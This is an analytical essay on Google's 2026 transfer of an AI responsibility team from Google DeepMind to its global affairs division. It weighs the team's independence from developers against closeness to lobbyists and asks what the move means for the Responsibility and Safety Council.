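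Daily News' *Google Moves AI Responsibility Team Out of DeepMind, Raising Safety Independence Concerns* reports that the responsibility team would still be able to use the laboratory's computers, and that other safety teams, which work on model behaviour, privacy and security, would stay where they were. These details would make the move less drastic, but they need better support because the article is an anonymous summary that names no sources. Even if they are correct, the team could use the computers to test a model but not to learn what the developers plan to build next.

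Most of what outsiders know about the transfer comes from one newspaper report. It is better supported than many reports based on unnamed staff, because the Journal saw documents and Google's reply did not dispute the move itself. But the report and its summaries appeared before the transfer, so they are evidence of what staff expected, not of what happened to their work afterwards.

### A reversal of the 2024 argument

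In April 2024, Pichai moved responsible AI teams into Google DeepMind to bring them closer to the developers. Just over two years later, Google moved a responsibility team away from the developers and said this would also improve safety. It is not clear how many of the people who arrived in 2024 were among the 90 who left.

Both arguments could be right if they apply to different kinds of work. A researcher trying to make a model less biased has to change how developers train it, which is difficult from another division. Someone deciding whether a nearly finished model is too dangerous needs access to that model, but may judge it more freely from outside the laboratory. If the team for model behaviour did stay in the laboratory, Google may have divided the work in roughly this way. It has not said so, and the responsibility team's studies of chatbots do not fit neatly into either category.

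### Whether the council's own staff moved

The Responsible Development and Innovation team helped prepare the council's assessments. If the team moved in September, the council lost much of its staff support inside the laboratory.

It probably moved, at least in part. In February, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) listed Helen King as vice president for responsibility at Google DeepMind. People who assessed whether projects were responsible would naturally have worked under her. Google also described the 90 people as "AI responsibility" staff, and their tests for dangerous abilities provide the kind of evidence used in such assessments.

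But the two names may not refer to the same group. No account of the transfer uses the name Responsible Development and Innovation. The psychological studies go beyond the work Google DeepMind had described for that team, so the 90 people may have included that team and several others. In March 2026 Google DeepMind wrote that it had teams for technical safety, ethics, governance, security and public engagement, any of which might have contributed people.

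The job advertisement for the Emerging Impacts team suggests that more than one group prepared cases for the council. If Emerging Impacts stayed in the laboratory, the council may still have had people nearby to prepare them. If it also moved to global affairs, most of the council's cases might now come from there.

### Distance from developers, closeness to lobbyists

The best argument for the transfer, though Google did not make it publicly, is that it separates the people who test Gemini for dangerous abilities from the manager responsible for releasing it on time. Without the transfer, the testers would have worked under that manager, Kavukcuoglu, and he would have controlled their budget even when their results delayed a launch. In global affairs they answer to someone else, and a manager above both divisions might have to settle their disagreements with the developers. This would correct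 a weakness of the 2024 arrangement, in which Hassabis was in charge of both groups.

Separating testers from developers can also make testing worse. Google's developers decide when testers see a new model and how much they learn about it. The April 2026 version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, its rules on severe risks, lists detecting dangerous abilities "throughout the model lifecycle" as a core part of such frameworks. Testers therefore need access to early versions of a model as well as the one the company wants to release. A tester in another division may be freer to object, but she may find out about problems later and so raise fewer objections.

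The move also gives the researchers a new conflict of interest. They might find, for example, that teenagers are becoming dependent on a chatbot while Google's lobbyists are telling legislators that chatbots need no new law. Without forbidding the paper, a manager could ask for milder language, as Google's lawyers did with Nicholas Carlini's paper, or for another month of checks, which could delay an accurate paper until after the legislators vote.

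Google's history makes this worry more credible. Its "sensitive topics" rules had already given policy staff a say in some research, and the researchers who moved in 2026 are now in the same division as the public policy staff. WIRED reported in *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog* that when Google moved its Responsible Innovation team into global affairs in 2022, some members feared their work would shift towards protecting the company.

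Working beside policy staff could help publication in some ways. Policy staff might see the value of warning governments about a hazard, and they are less likely than product managers to worry that a paper will reveal a training method. A study of biological risk could conceivably come out sooner if the person approving it cared more about informing regulators than about keeping secrets from OpenAI.

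The effect probably depends on the subject of the paper. Google has promised to publish information about severe risks from its models, so its lobbyists would have trouble keeping those test results completely hidden. It has made no comparable promise about studies of loneliness or dependence, and it can release a chatbot without publishing any. For such studies, being closer to the lobbyists seems more likely to do harm than being further from the developers is to do good. Testing this judgement would take several years of the team's publications, preferably including a paper that criticised Gemini.

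### The council after the transfer

King's position is now hard to reconcile with Google DeepMind's 2023 description of the council as a group of its own senior leaders. If King moved to global affairs with her team, she is a senior leader at Google but no longer at the laboratory. Google may have changed the membership rule, made an exception for her, or given her a position in both organizations.

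The split could make the council more willing to object. King would no longer depend on Kavukcuoglu for her job, and her co-chair Lila Ibrahim, as the laboratory's chief operating officer, could still get its managers to listen. But a co-chair from global affairs might also bring that division's concerns into a review that is supposed to be about the AI Principles. If King opposed a paper on how chatbots affect children, its authors might reasonably wonder whether she was worried about children or about a bill in Congress.

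Preparing a case may also become harder. In the invented study of viral mutations, a specialist from the responsibility team would previously have belonged to the same laboratory as the authors. She could have looked at the code, asked why they had included a particular table, and suggested leaving it out early in the drafting. After the transfer, the authors would have to share unpublished results with another division. If they hesitated, or if the laboratory limited her access to protect its secrets, the council would receive a less thorough assessment.

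The move's effect on model approval is less obvious. Google (2026) had already described the Launch Review forum, which belongs to Google DeepMind, as the body that approves model releases. The responsibility team's test results could therefore come from global affairs while Google DeepMind still decided whether to release a model.

A few signs suggest that the council continued to exist. On 25 August 2026, shortly before the transfer, Google wrote on its public policy website that its approach to robotics safety ranged from practical safeguards to "collaborations with experts, policymakers, and our Responsibility and Safety Council". This is weak evidence about the council's power, because "collaborations" could mean that the council advises developers or that it must approve their plans. The passage also groups the council with people who have no authority over Google DeepMind's releases.

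Google DeepMind's website still listed Ibrahim and King as the council's co-chairs in late November, so the council probably survived the reorganization and King probably kept her seat. However, the company may not have updated the page since March.
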